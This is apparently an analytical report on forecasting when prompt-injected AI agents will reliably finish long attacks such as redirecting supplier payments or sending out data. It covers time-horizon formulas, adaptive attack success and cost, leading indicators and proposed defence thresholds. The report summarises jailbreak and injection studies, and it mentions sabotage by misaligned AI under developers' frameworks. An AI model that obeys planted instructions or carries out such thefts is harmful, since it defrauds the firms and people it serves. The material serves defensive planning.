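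The argument that hijacking will be slow to become dependable rests on Spectre and Rowhammer, hardware attacks that researchers have demonstrated but criminals mostly ignore. Attackers may keep preferring easier methods, as the people behind the Nx attack did when they stole credentials without needing any agent's help. But Spectre and Rowhammer usually require great skill and a foothold on the victim's machine, whereas anyone can email a firm whose agent reads its mail. Criminals could still mostly ignore hijacking if models become very hard to hijack and firms give them access to little worth stealing. That would require deliberate defences, which firms would have to maintain as agents improved.

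## Methods for forecasting the change

Firms need time to strengthen their defences, so it would help them to know roughly when hijacked agents will be able to finish long attacks. Forecasters can extend the trend in agents' abilities, estimate rare failures from small tests, fit a statistical model to observed attacks, or ask experts. Each approach has a track record in a related field, but nobody has shown that any of them predicts successful hijackings.

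### Months until an attack becomes dependable

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of h hours at the success rate an attacker needs, and that horizons double every d months. After t months, the newest agents will have a horizon of h × 2^(t/d). An attack that would take a skilled person H hours becomes dependable when the horizon reaches H, so the wait in months is

t = d × log2(H/h)

If the horizon is one hour and doubles every four months, it will reach 16 hours, the length of the attack, after four doublings, or 16 months.

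METR measures horizons by running each agent six times on every task in a set of more than a hundred, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which predicted success falls to 50% or 80% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). These tasks are now nearly too easy to measure the latest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarizes METR's results, lists the longest horizons as 16 hours or more for 50% success and three to four hours for 80%. It gives a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days (4.2 months). The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

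If the 80% horizon was 3.5 hours in April 2026, agents would succeed at a 16-hour attack 80% of the time about nine months later, in January 2027. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 104 to 158 days, which gives a narrow range of dates, from late November 2026 to late March 2027.

Errors in the horizon matter more, because a horizon that is too long by a factor of two makes the forecast too early by one doubling time. METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which shifts the forecast by about four months each way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons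 by a factor of 2.3, and so the forecast by five months. The doubling time changed more when METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, with its estimate for the period since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131.

The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. An agent that can do the 3-minute tasks can therefore also do most of the 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more improvement. Attacks that take people 2 to 30 minutes would become dependable at nearly the same time, instead of more than a year apart as the formula implies.

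An attacker who needs 99% success has to wait much longer, but it is hard to tell how much longer. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the half-life model would put 99% success at a 16-hour attack about 26 months away, while Hamilton's curve with κ at 0.6 would put it about 43 months away. The difference matters mainly for attacks on a single valuable target.

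### Whether attacks resemble the test tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, which real work often isn't. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If attacks were as messy as that work, the formula's forecast would be too early by five doublings, or about 21 months.

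But agents are getting better at messy work too. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index can't be converted into hours, but such a large rise in 13 months makes it hard to argue that progress is limited to tidy benchmark tasks.

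Most attacks probably resemble METR's tasks more than research at OpenAI. An instruction to replace one bank account number with another is clear, and the attacker can easily check whether it worked. But the agent has to find its way around unfamiliar software, so H for the building firm should be the time a competent temp would need on the first morning, not the minute it takes the bookkeeper. METR's human times are suitable here because its testers usually had little background on the task.

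An attacker who can test goals beforehand may not need to wait until the date the formula gives. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Whether a hijacked agent is as able as a willing one

METR measures time horizons for agents that are trying to do what their user asked. Applying these horizons to attacks assumes that a hijacked agent works as well for the attacker, and the evidence on this is mixed.

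In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as mathematics problems, and then used jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) to make them answer. The answers were up to 92% less accurate than those of the same models without the refusal training. A convoluted prompt can evidently make a model worse at the task it is being used for.

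The tests by Evtimov and colleagues show less sign of such a loss, since o1 completed about the same share of attacks when hijacked as it did of ordinary tasks when undisturbed. An injection that reads like a normal step in the work probably impairs the agent little, while a long, strange text may impair it a lot. If an injection halved the agent's effective horizon, the attacker would have to wait one more doubling time, or about four months. Researchers could test for the loss directly by giving the same agent the same goal, once from its user and once through an injection, and comparing the completion rates.

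### Two checks against the past

The formula can be checked against past results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures horizons on hacking tasks and limits how much text the agent may process. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. An eight-hour task is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings away. With AISI's February 2026 estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, the formula would have predicted that agents would reach eight hours about 23 months after that release, in late summer 2027. With AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months, it would have predicted the end of 2028.

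It actually took about seven months. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six in every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had measured human times for few of them, but the formula was still wrong by more than a year.

For the attacks that Evtimov and colleagues tested, the formula would have made the opposite error and predicted success too early. Changing the email address on an account takes a person perhaps two minutes. Extrapolated back from a task length of 3.5 hours in April 2026, the formula implies that agents could do this 80% of the time by late 2023. In the spring of 2025, hijacked agents still failed at attacks of this kind at least four times out of five. The attacks required clicking through websites, a skill that METR's software tasks barely test.

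The forecast should therefore use a horizon measured on the kind of work the attack requires. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but from very different starting points. Horizons differ even between related fields. METR puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, while Lyptus Research puts it at roughly three hours for offensive hacking, doubling every 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For an attack that involves breaking into other systems, using the software figure instead of the hacking figure would make the forecast date 11 months earlier.

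### Jumps off the trend

Mythos Preview beat AISI's trend because it was an unusually large advance in one skill. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale and fitted a straight line to the scores of the leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

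The benchmarks mostly test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found it less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at discovering flaws, because spending on the search surged along with discoveries after its release. General ability did not jump in the same way. METR (2026) tested the later Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, although the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit.

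A forecaster watching only general benchmarks would have missed the change in exploitation. Hijacked agents would then have become dangerous sooner than the forecaster expected in attacks that require breaking into a second computer, but not in attacks that only require editing a supplier's record.

A jump of j months shortens the wait to d × log2(H/h) − j. If the wait would have been nine months, a seven-month jump leaves two. Across Epoch AI's whole interval, the forecast date ranges from six months from now to about four months ago. Nobody can forecast the size of the next jump from a record this short, so a sensible plan allows for the date to arrive more than half a year early.

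Jumps can also occur between versions of one model. The early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and Epoch AI thinks this explains why some people saw no jump. The April version was much stronger. AISI found that the newer version completed a simulated attack no model had finished before. A firm that tests an agent once and assumes the result still applies because the model's name is the same could miss such a change.

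### Estimating rare failures from a small test

Time horizons help predict whether a hijacked agent will finish an attack, but not how often an agent will be hijacked. A firm might try 1,000 injections on its agent, see every one fail, and still want to know what will happen when the agent reads 100,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for questions like this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A text that doesn't produce a harmful behaviour on one try might still produce it one time in 10,000, so they measure the probability p that each text produces it. The danger comes mainly from the few texts with the highest p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other rare extremes, describes how the highest values grow as a sample gets larger.

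Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of the share of texts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The best text among n should have a score that only about one in n exceeds, so setting aψ + b equal to ln(1/n) gives

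ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

In terms of the original probabilities, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of texts grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 injections works 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter, the best of 10,000 will work 0.6% of the time, the best of 100,000 about 2%, and the best of a million about 5%. The firm would be unlikely to detect any of these success rates by trying each of its 1,000 injections once.

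Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

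Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, which researchers can calculate directly. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled many answers to each request and counted how many contained a key piece of information. The forecasts in that test were wrong by an average of 17 percentage points, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

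Applying this to agents would take a lot of compute. A hijacking unfolds over several actions, so nobody can calculate its probability from the model in one step, and measuring a probability of 0.01% takes tens of thousands of runs. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping texts early if they are unlikely to be among the best, which would reduce the compute needed but not eliminate it.

They also assume that the later texts come from the same source as those in the test, and they did not study attackers who adapt. This severely limits the method's use for hijacking. Extrapolating from the original injections that Chen and colleagues tested could not have reliably predicted how much better the revised ones worked. The method is better suited to forecasting what a large volume of unrevised injections will do, such as those that agents now encounter on the web.

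### Attackers that are smarter or weaker than their targets

Attackers increasingly use one model to write attacks on another, so the two models' relative ability may help predict how often attacks work. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested four kinds of jailbreak on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first retrained the attackers not to refuse, and they measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

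Their model uses the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches percentages onto a scale without ends. For each target, they fit a straight line:

logit(attack success) = α + β × δ

Here δ is the capability gap, the attacker's logit score on MMLU-Pro minus the target's. Suppose that attacks succeed half the time when the two are equal, and that β is 2. An attacker scoring 62% would then succeed 50% of the time against a target that also scored 62%, but only 14% of the time against one that scored 80%. If the attacker switched to a model that scored 80%, its success rate would return to 50%. (The values of α and β are invented to show the calculation.)

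A curve of this shape explained 83% of the variation in vulnerability across target models, but only after Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted. They also fitted curves to one model family at a time and tested them on models from other families. The Qwen2.5 curve transferred best and closely matched the results for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models. A forecaster who had picked another family's curve in advance would have made larger errors.

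As the exceptions suggest, the curve's main weakness is that it uses capability as a proxy for safety training, which the researchers could not measure. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, a model's capability was only weakly linked to its resistance to injection, and resistance differed greatly between developers. The curve also comes from jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, so α and β would have to be measured again for hijacking.

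The effect of a better attacker on an unchanged agent probably does carry over. Among the models tested, average attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's ability. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If they trail by about as much in writing attacks, a firm that keeps the same model for a year will face freely available attackers as capable as its own agent for roughly half of that year.

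### Learning from observed attacks

Defenders of ordinary software already have a forecast based on recorded attacks. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Every day, EPSS gives each flaw in the CVE list a probability that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days.

A machine-learning model calculates the score from more than a thousand facts about the flaw, including its age and type, the software's maker, whether exploit code is public, whether Metasploit contains an exploit for it, and how much attention it is getting. Security companies supply records of detected attacks, and the model learns which facts tended to precede them.

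FIRST tested the third version of EPSS on attacks seen in 2023. A company that patched every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 10% would have patched 2.7% of all flaws. Of those, 65% came under attack that month, and they made up 63% of all the flaws attacked. Patching every flaw with a severity rating of "high" or above would have covered 82% of the attacked flaws, but it would have meant patching more than half of all flaws, only 4% of which came under attack. EPSS is therefore a great help in deciding what to patch first, but a company using it at that 10% threshold would still have missed more than a third of the attacked flaws.

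An equivalent of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) for agents might estimate the probability that a given type of injection will succeed against a given agent within 30 days. Its inputs would be the model and its version, the agent's permissions, the kinds of outside text it reads, the number of steps the attack needs, and whether a working example is public. Data on outcomes would be much harder to get. EPSS is trained on thousands of flaws that attackers exploited and many more that they didn't, while the public record contains only a few well-documented attacks on agents.

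Companies that run agents could supply the missing data. Even at a low success rate, a collection of injections as large as the one Chen and colleagues made could yield hundreds of successes. The companies would have to record failures as well, record separately whether the agent was hijacked and whether it finished the attack, and describe both in the same way. They would also need a shared list of attack types, because there is no equivalent of a CVE number for agents.

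Even with plenty of data, a scoring system would have trouble with new models. A software flaw stays the same until someone patches it, so last month's attacks help predict next month's. With agents, a new release can suddenly change both the hijack rate and the completion rate. Developers would have to rerun a standard set of attacks on each release and add the results before the score was useful.

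### Asking experts

Some factors have no benchmark or record, such as how many criminals will try an attack or how often a bookkeeper will notice it. Forecasters can estimate these through expert elicitation, in which an organiser asks several specialists for a number and a range, usually lets them see each other's reasoning, and combines their revised answers. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for AI-assisted hacking in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their pilot study, experts used results from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, to estimate probabilities for a real attack. Elicitation fills a gap the other methods leave, because a benchmark score alone doesn't measure how much damage would follow. But nobody can check the estimates until enough attacks have happened.

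Forecasts of capability are easier to check. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for the previous record holder. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low.

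Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours for a date nearly a year away spanned 1.4 doublings, or about six months of progress. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which already existed, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 15 months of progress. Cotra's range was narrower, but the two can't be compared exactly because hers covered 60% of the probability instead of 95%.

Her method also shows why experts may not add independent evidence. She started with METR's trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and raised the figure because recent progress looked faster. If ten experts all started from the same trend, their agreement would mostly reflect that trend. Experts are more useful for estimating factors that have no trend data.

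### Illustrative forecasts for short and long attacks

The table applies the formula to three lengths of attack. Each date is when the leading agents would complete 80% of the attacks they take up, if their horizon was 3.5 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 129 days. The third column assumes a jump as large as the one Epoch AI found. The last column assumes that attacks are as messy as the work inside OpenAI, which would make the true horizon 33 times shorter. The dates illustrate how much the assumptions matter and are not predictions with known odds.

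| Time a skilled person would need | Trend alone | Seven-month jump | Horizon 33 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Summer 2025 | Early 2025 | Spring 2027 |
| 16 hours | Early 2027 | Mid-2026 | Autumn 2028 |
| 40 hours | Mid-2027 | End of 2026 | Spring 2029 |

For short attacks, direct tests are better evidence than the formula. In tests by Liao and colleagues, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 completed nearly every attack they attempted, mostly on goals that would take a person minutes. The leading agents have therefore almost certainly passed 80% for simple goals on a desktop or command line. Agents built on open-weight models are probably close behind, since AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. For short attacks in unfamiliar or awkward software, agents could plausibly pass 80% between now and the middle of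 2027.

For attacks of about two working days, the change plausibly happens between mid-2026, which has already passed, and late 2028. The best direct evidence is AISI's simulated break-in to a company network, which *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a 32-step attack. The April version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If errors are independent, completing all 32 steps 60% of the time requires a success rate of about 98.4% per step, and completing them 80% of the time requires about 99.3%.

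Those agents were willing to attack, however, and the network had no active defences. They could also process up to 100 million tokens, far more than most firms would allow for a routine task such as processing invoices. A hijacked agent that used that many tokens would be slow, expensive and easier to notice, so spending limits and monitoring may still hold back long attacks once agents are competent enough to carry them out.

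## Leading indicators and thresholds for stronger defences

The forecasts for attacks of about two working days range from mid-2026 to late 2028, which is too wide for a firm to prepare for a single date. The firm can instead watch leading indicators, measurements that tend to change before real harm occurs. For each indicator, it can set in advance a threshold at which a stated defence must be in place. An indicator is useful only if somebody can measure it and it changes early enough to leave time to put the defence in place.

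### Six candidate indicators

| Indicator | What it measures | Who could collect it | When it moves | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate on multi-step theft | Whether hijacked agents can finish a hard attack | Developers, government institutes, researchers | On a model's release, before criminals have tried it | Step limits can hold it at zero, and resistant models give few hijacked runs |
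| Success within many adaptive attempts | Resistance to a persistent attacker | Developers, security firms, universities | On a release, and when attackers get better models | Results vary greatly between tests |
| Cost of a successful attack | Whether attacks could pay | The same groups | Before attacks become profitable | Averages can omit failed attempts, and attackers' models get cheaper |
| Attack tools on sale | Whether people without skill can attack | Threat-intelligence firms, police | Shortly before mass attacks, or during them | Sellers exaggerate, and private tools stay hidden |
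| Delay from demonstration to criminal use | How much warning a demonstration gives | Security agencies, incident databases | After attacks begin | It omits demonstrations that nobody uses |
| Agents' permissions | How much a hijacked agent could damage | The firm that runs the agents | Before any attack | Listed permissions can understate what an agent can reach |

The rate at which hijacked agents complete attacks is the most direct test of whether their incompetence still protects anyone. A new test should allow agents as many steps as they get in deployment, instead of the ten that Liao and colleagues allowed in 2025.

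The completion rate is hard to measure on models that resist injections. If attacks hijack an agent in only ten of 1,000 runs and it completes the theft in all ten, the true completion rate could still be as low as about 74%. To show that hijacked agents finish fewer than 10% of thefts, a tester needs about 29 hijacked runs without a completed theft. When hijacked runs are scarce, the tester can measure the agent's skill without hijacking it by asking it to do a harmless job with the same steps, such as sending a file to the user's own second account.

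Adaptive tests matter because results from fixed attacks can be very misleading. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B to resist injections and compared it with the same model under an older defence, Meta-SecAlign. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded 0% of the time against the new defence and 2.2% against the old one. When an attacker could make up to 800 revised attempts at each of 80 tasks, the attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the new defence and 78.8% against the old one.

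A threshold for adaptive success has to specify the test and the number of attempts. The same attacker succeeded on 11.3% of tasks against GPT-5.5, but the attacker in *BrowseSafe++* achieved 28.5% of the goals that involved changing something, with only 64 attempts. The test also has to stay current. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their public competition with new scenarios and models each time, because old attacks soon stop being relevant.

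Developers may not need hundreds of people for such tests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an automated attacker that finds at least as many ways past its safeguards as all its bug bounty participants combined. That system attacks filters against biological weapons, but a similar one could test every new model for agent hijacking within days.

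### What a successful attack costs

In the adaptive test, Chen, Peng and colleagues also recorded the cost of each successful attack. The mean was $5.92 with the older defence and $34.90 with their training. An undefended model cost $0.88 to break.

| Target | Tasks broken, of 80 | Mean cost of a success | Median cost of a success | Cost per success if the attacker gives up at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
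| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 65 | $0.88 | $0.43 | $1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 63 | $5.92 | $2.56 | $6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 7 | $34.90 | $13.20 | $264 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | $8.64 | $1.44 | $23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | $2.68 | $0.91 | $2 |

The means and medians count only successful attacks, so they leave out whatever the attacker spent on tasks it never broke. The last column is a rough correction. Suppose the attacker gives up on any task after spending the median cost of a success. Against SecPO, he would spend at most $13.20 on each of 80 tasks, or $1,056, and break four of them, for $264 each. Against the older defence he would pay about $6. By this measure, the new training made attacks about 40 times as expensive, not six times. (With only seven successes against SecPO, the 40 is very approximate.)

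Cheaper attacking models could cancel most of that gain. The published costs come from an attacker built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost about 15 cents per attempt against SecPO. The team has since released a version with cheaper models that can make 800 attempts at each of 80 tasks for under $200, or about a third of a cent per attempt. The cheaper models may write worse attacks, so the real saving is probably less than fiftyfold. The team also found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to build attacks, while Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models complied. The relevant indicator is therefore the price of the best model that will build attacks.

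Even $264 would deter few fraudsters if a redirected payment brings in $2,000. A real attacker has other expenses, such as getting a copy of the agent to practise on and collecting the money without being caught, but finding a text that works is now a small part of the total cost. Paying people to find one can also be cheap. The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues had $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, less than $5 each, although the prizes don't reflect what the participants' time was worth.

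### Signs from criminals, and from inside the firm

The sale of automated attack tools is a late indicator. When criminals began mass SQL injection in 2008, the operators of Asprox did not get their automated tool until weeks after the first big wave, so a defender watching for such tools would have had no warning of that wave. An advertisement is also weak evidence, because sellers can lie about how well a tool works. Repeat customers would be better evidence, as would a seller who accepts payment only for successful attacks. As of August 2026, there were no public reports of either for the criminal tools then under development.

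The delay between a demonstration and its criminal use is more useful for planning than as a warning. At Cline, the attacker used a researcher's method eight days after the researcher published it. One case can't give an average, but a firm that needs nine months to rebuild its agent can't wait for a demonstration before it starts. To measure the delay, somebody would have to list demonstrations as they appear, keep the unused ones on the list, and record how many of them criminals have used after 30 days and after a year. Otherwise the figure will have the same fault as Mandiant's time to exploit, which covers only flaws that were exploited.

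A firm can track its own agents' permissions without outside help. The largest loss that one hijacked run could cause without another person's approval is a better measure than the number of permissions, which can understate the risk. Cline's bug-sorting agent, for example, seemed harmless until someone noticed which files it shared. The potential loss jumps as soon as somebody connects the payment system, perhaps months before an attacker takes an interest, and the firm can reduce it the same day.

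### When to start building a defence

Suppose the building firm forecasts when long attacks on its agent will become dependable. The median is 16 months away, and there is a one-in-ten chance of it happening within 5 months (the 10% quantile). The defence the firm wants takes 9 months to deploy, so judging by the median, the firm has 7 months to spare.

The lead-time rule uses the early quantile instead. If Q is that quantile and D is the time needed to deploy the defence, the firm should start when

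Q ≤ D

The firm should start preparing the defence now, because that takes nine months and the forecast gives a 10% chance that the attacks become dependable within five. To keep the chance of being caught unprepared at 10%, it would have had to start four months ago. If the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed, starting today leaves a 26% chance that the attacks become dependable before the defence is ready, and waiting seven months raises that to 50%. Either way, the firm needs a stopgap, such as removing the agent's right to edit suppliers' records until the defence is ready.

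D should also include the time between tests. A firm that tests its agent twice a year may not notice a change for six months, so it needs 15 months' notice instead of 9. Testing each new model before switching to it removes most of that delay.

The firm still has to choose which quantile to use, and the cost rule helps with this. If a defence costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it pays when the probability of harm p satisfies

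p > C/L

This mirrors the attacker's break-even rule. C includes the value of the work the agent can no longer do, and both sides must cover the same period. If a year of the defence costs the building firm $5,000 and would prevent a $50,000 loss, the firm should adopt it once the probability of harm that year exceeds 10%. If the defence stops only 80% of such losses, L falls to $40,000 and the threshold rises to 12.5%.

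A dependable attack does harm only if somebody uses it. If the firm has a one-in-three chance of being attacked once attacks are dependable, its chance of harm reaches 10% when the chance that attacks are dependable reaches 30%. On the same forecast, that happens at about 10 months, so the firm could wait one more month before starting. This is a weak reason to wait, because nobody has good figures for how often firms like it will be attacked.

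For a company with $5 million at stake and a defence that costs $50,000 a year, the threshold would be 1%. No forecast of AI progress is reliable enough to locate a 1% quantile, so the company should deploy the defence without waiting for one.

### CISA's deadlines for ordinary flaws

The US government already uses triggers of this kind for ordinary software. In June 2026, CISA (2026) set new deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws, warning that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. According to the security company Tenable, the earlier rules treated every flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws alike. The deadline now also depends on whether the system can be reached from the internet, whether the attack can be automated, and whether a successful attack gives total control. The table condenses the 16 cases in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE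 THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

| Outsiders can reach it | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Deadline if on the exploited list | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a search for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a search for intruders | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a search for intruders | 60 days |
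| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The top row requires action within three days even if no attack is known. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can spend money would fit that row fairly well, because anyone can email it and a program can write and send the injections.

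The definition of partial control covers exploits that give an attacker an "importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control", meaning a small random chance of it. An attack that an agent nearly always fails at therefore counts as partial control. Once a better model makes the same attack reliable, it counts as total control, and the deadline for a flaw in the top row's position drops from 14 days to 3.

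This is only an analogy, because the deadlines apply to specific flaws in specific software. They could cover an ordinary bug in an agent's browser extension, but not a model's general tendency to follow planted text, which has no patch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, by the law firm Wiley, calls three days extremely aggressive and notes that the deadline assumes a patch or other mitigation already exists. For agents, a deadline that short is realistic only for a quick measure such as removing a permission. CISA accepts similar measures. Taking a system off the internet can change its deadline, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains.

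A deadline doesn't guarantee that anyone will meet it. CISA's 2021 rules had no penalties for agencies that were late, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations in general fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median fix took 43 days, according to the email security company Paubox. Most of those organisations didn't have to follow CISA's rules. Agencies have 180 days from June, until 7 December 2026, to comply with the new rules, according to VulnCheck. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, has set the same date for its matching rules.

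CISA also relaxed the rules for minor flaws. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Strict deadlines are easier to meet when they apply to so few flaws.

### Thresholds in AI developers' frameworks

The leading AI developers' own thresholds concern catastrophes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four: two for AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. None covers hijacking, so although Anthropic publishes hijacking results for its models, no result would trigger a safeguard under this policy.

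The threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to one for hijacking. It applies to AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage if something directed them towards it, "deliberately or inadvertently". An attacker who hijacked an agent inside an AI company might supply that direction. While the risk is only plausible, the policy allows a developer's safety argument to "rely heavily on capability limitations", which openly accepts security through incompetence for a limited time. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy calls for restrictions on what the AI can do, monitoring, and evidence about its behaviour. A framework for hijacking could follow the same sequence, as long as someone keeps checking whether agents are still too incompetent to carry out the sabotage.

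The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control. Neither has a threshold for how easily attackers can hijack a model. The cybersecurity thresholds measure only a model's skill, but they are still relevant because a model that can break into networks for a user could do the same for someone who hijacks it.

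Google DeepMind's framework contains a version of the lead-time rule. Its tests have alert thresholds low enough to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Anthropic once had a similar rule, with a sixfold safety margin in the scale of training. In 2024 it admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such margins confidently, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, it added that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

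Anthropic has also weakened its commitments about what it will do when a threshold is crossed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic still activated part of the policy in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). But a firm that uses agents can't rely on any of these frameworks to determine when hijacking has become dangerous, so it needs its own thresholds.

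### Proposed thresholds for three kinds of agent

The thresholds below are illustrative proposals, not an existing standard. They apply to agents that read text from strangers. "Adaptive success" means the share of goals that an attacker achieves within 64 attempts, as in *BrowseSafe++*.

| Agent | Proposed threshold | Defence that must then be in place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
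| Read-only: can answer its user but send nothing elsewhere | 25% adaptive success at changing the answer | A detector that checks pages, and links to sources so that users can verify important claims | Passed by all seven agents tested |
| Able to send data | 5% adaptive success at sending data, or a 10% completion rate on multi-step theft | Approved recipients only, and no private files in a run that reads strangers' text | Probably passed |
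| Able to spend money or change systems, basic level | None: required from the first day | A spending limit, and confirmation outside the agent for anything irreversible | Already due |
| Able to spend money or change systems, strict level | 10% completion rate on attacks that use only permitted actions | A plan fixed before the agent reads outside text, and a person who checks each new payee | Not yet measured |

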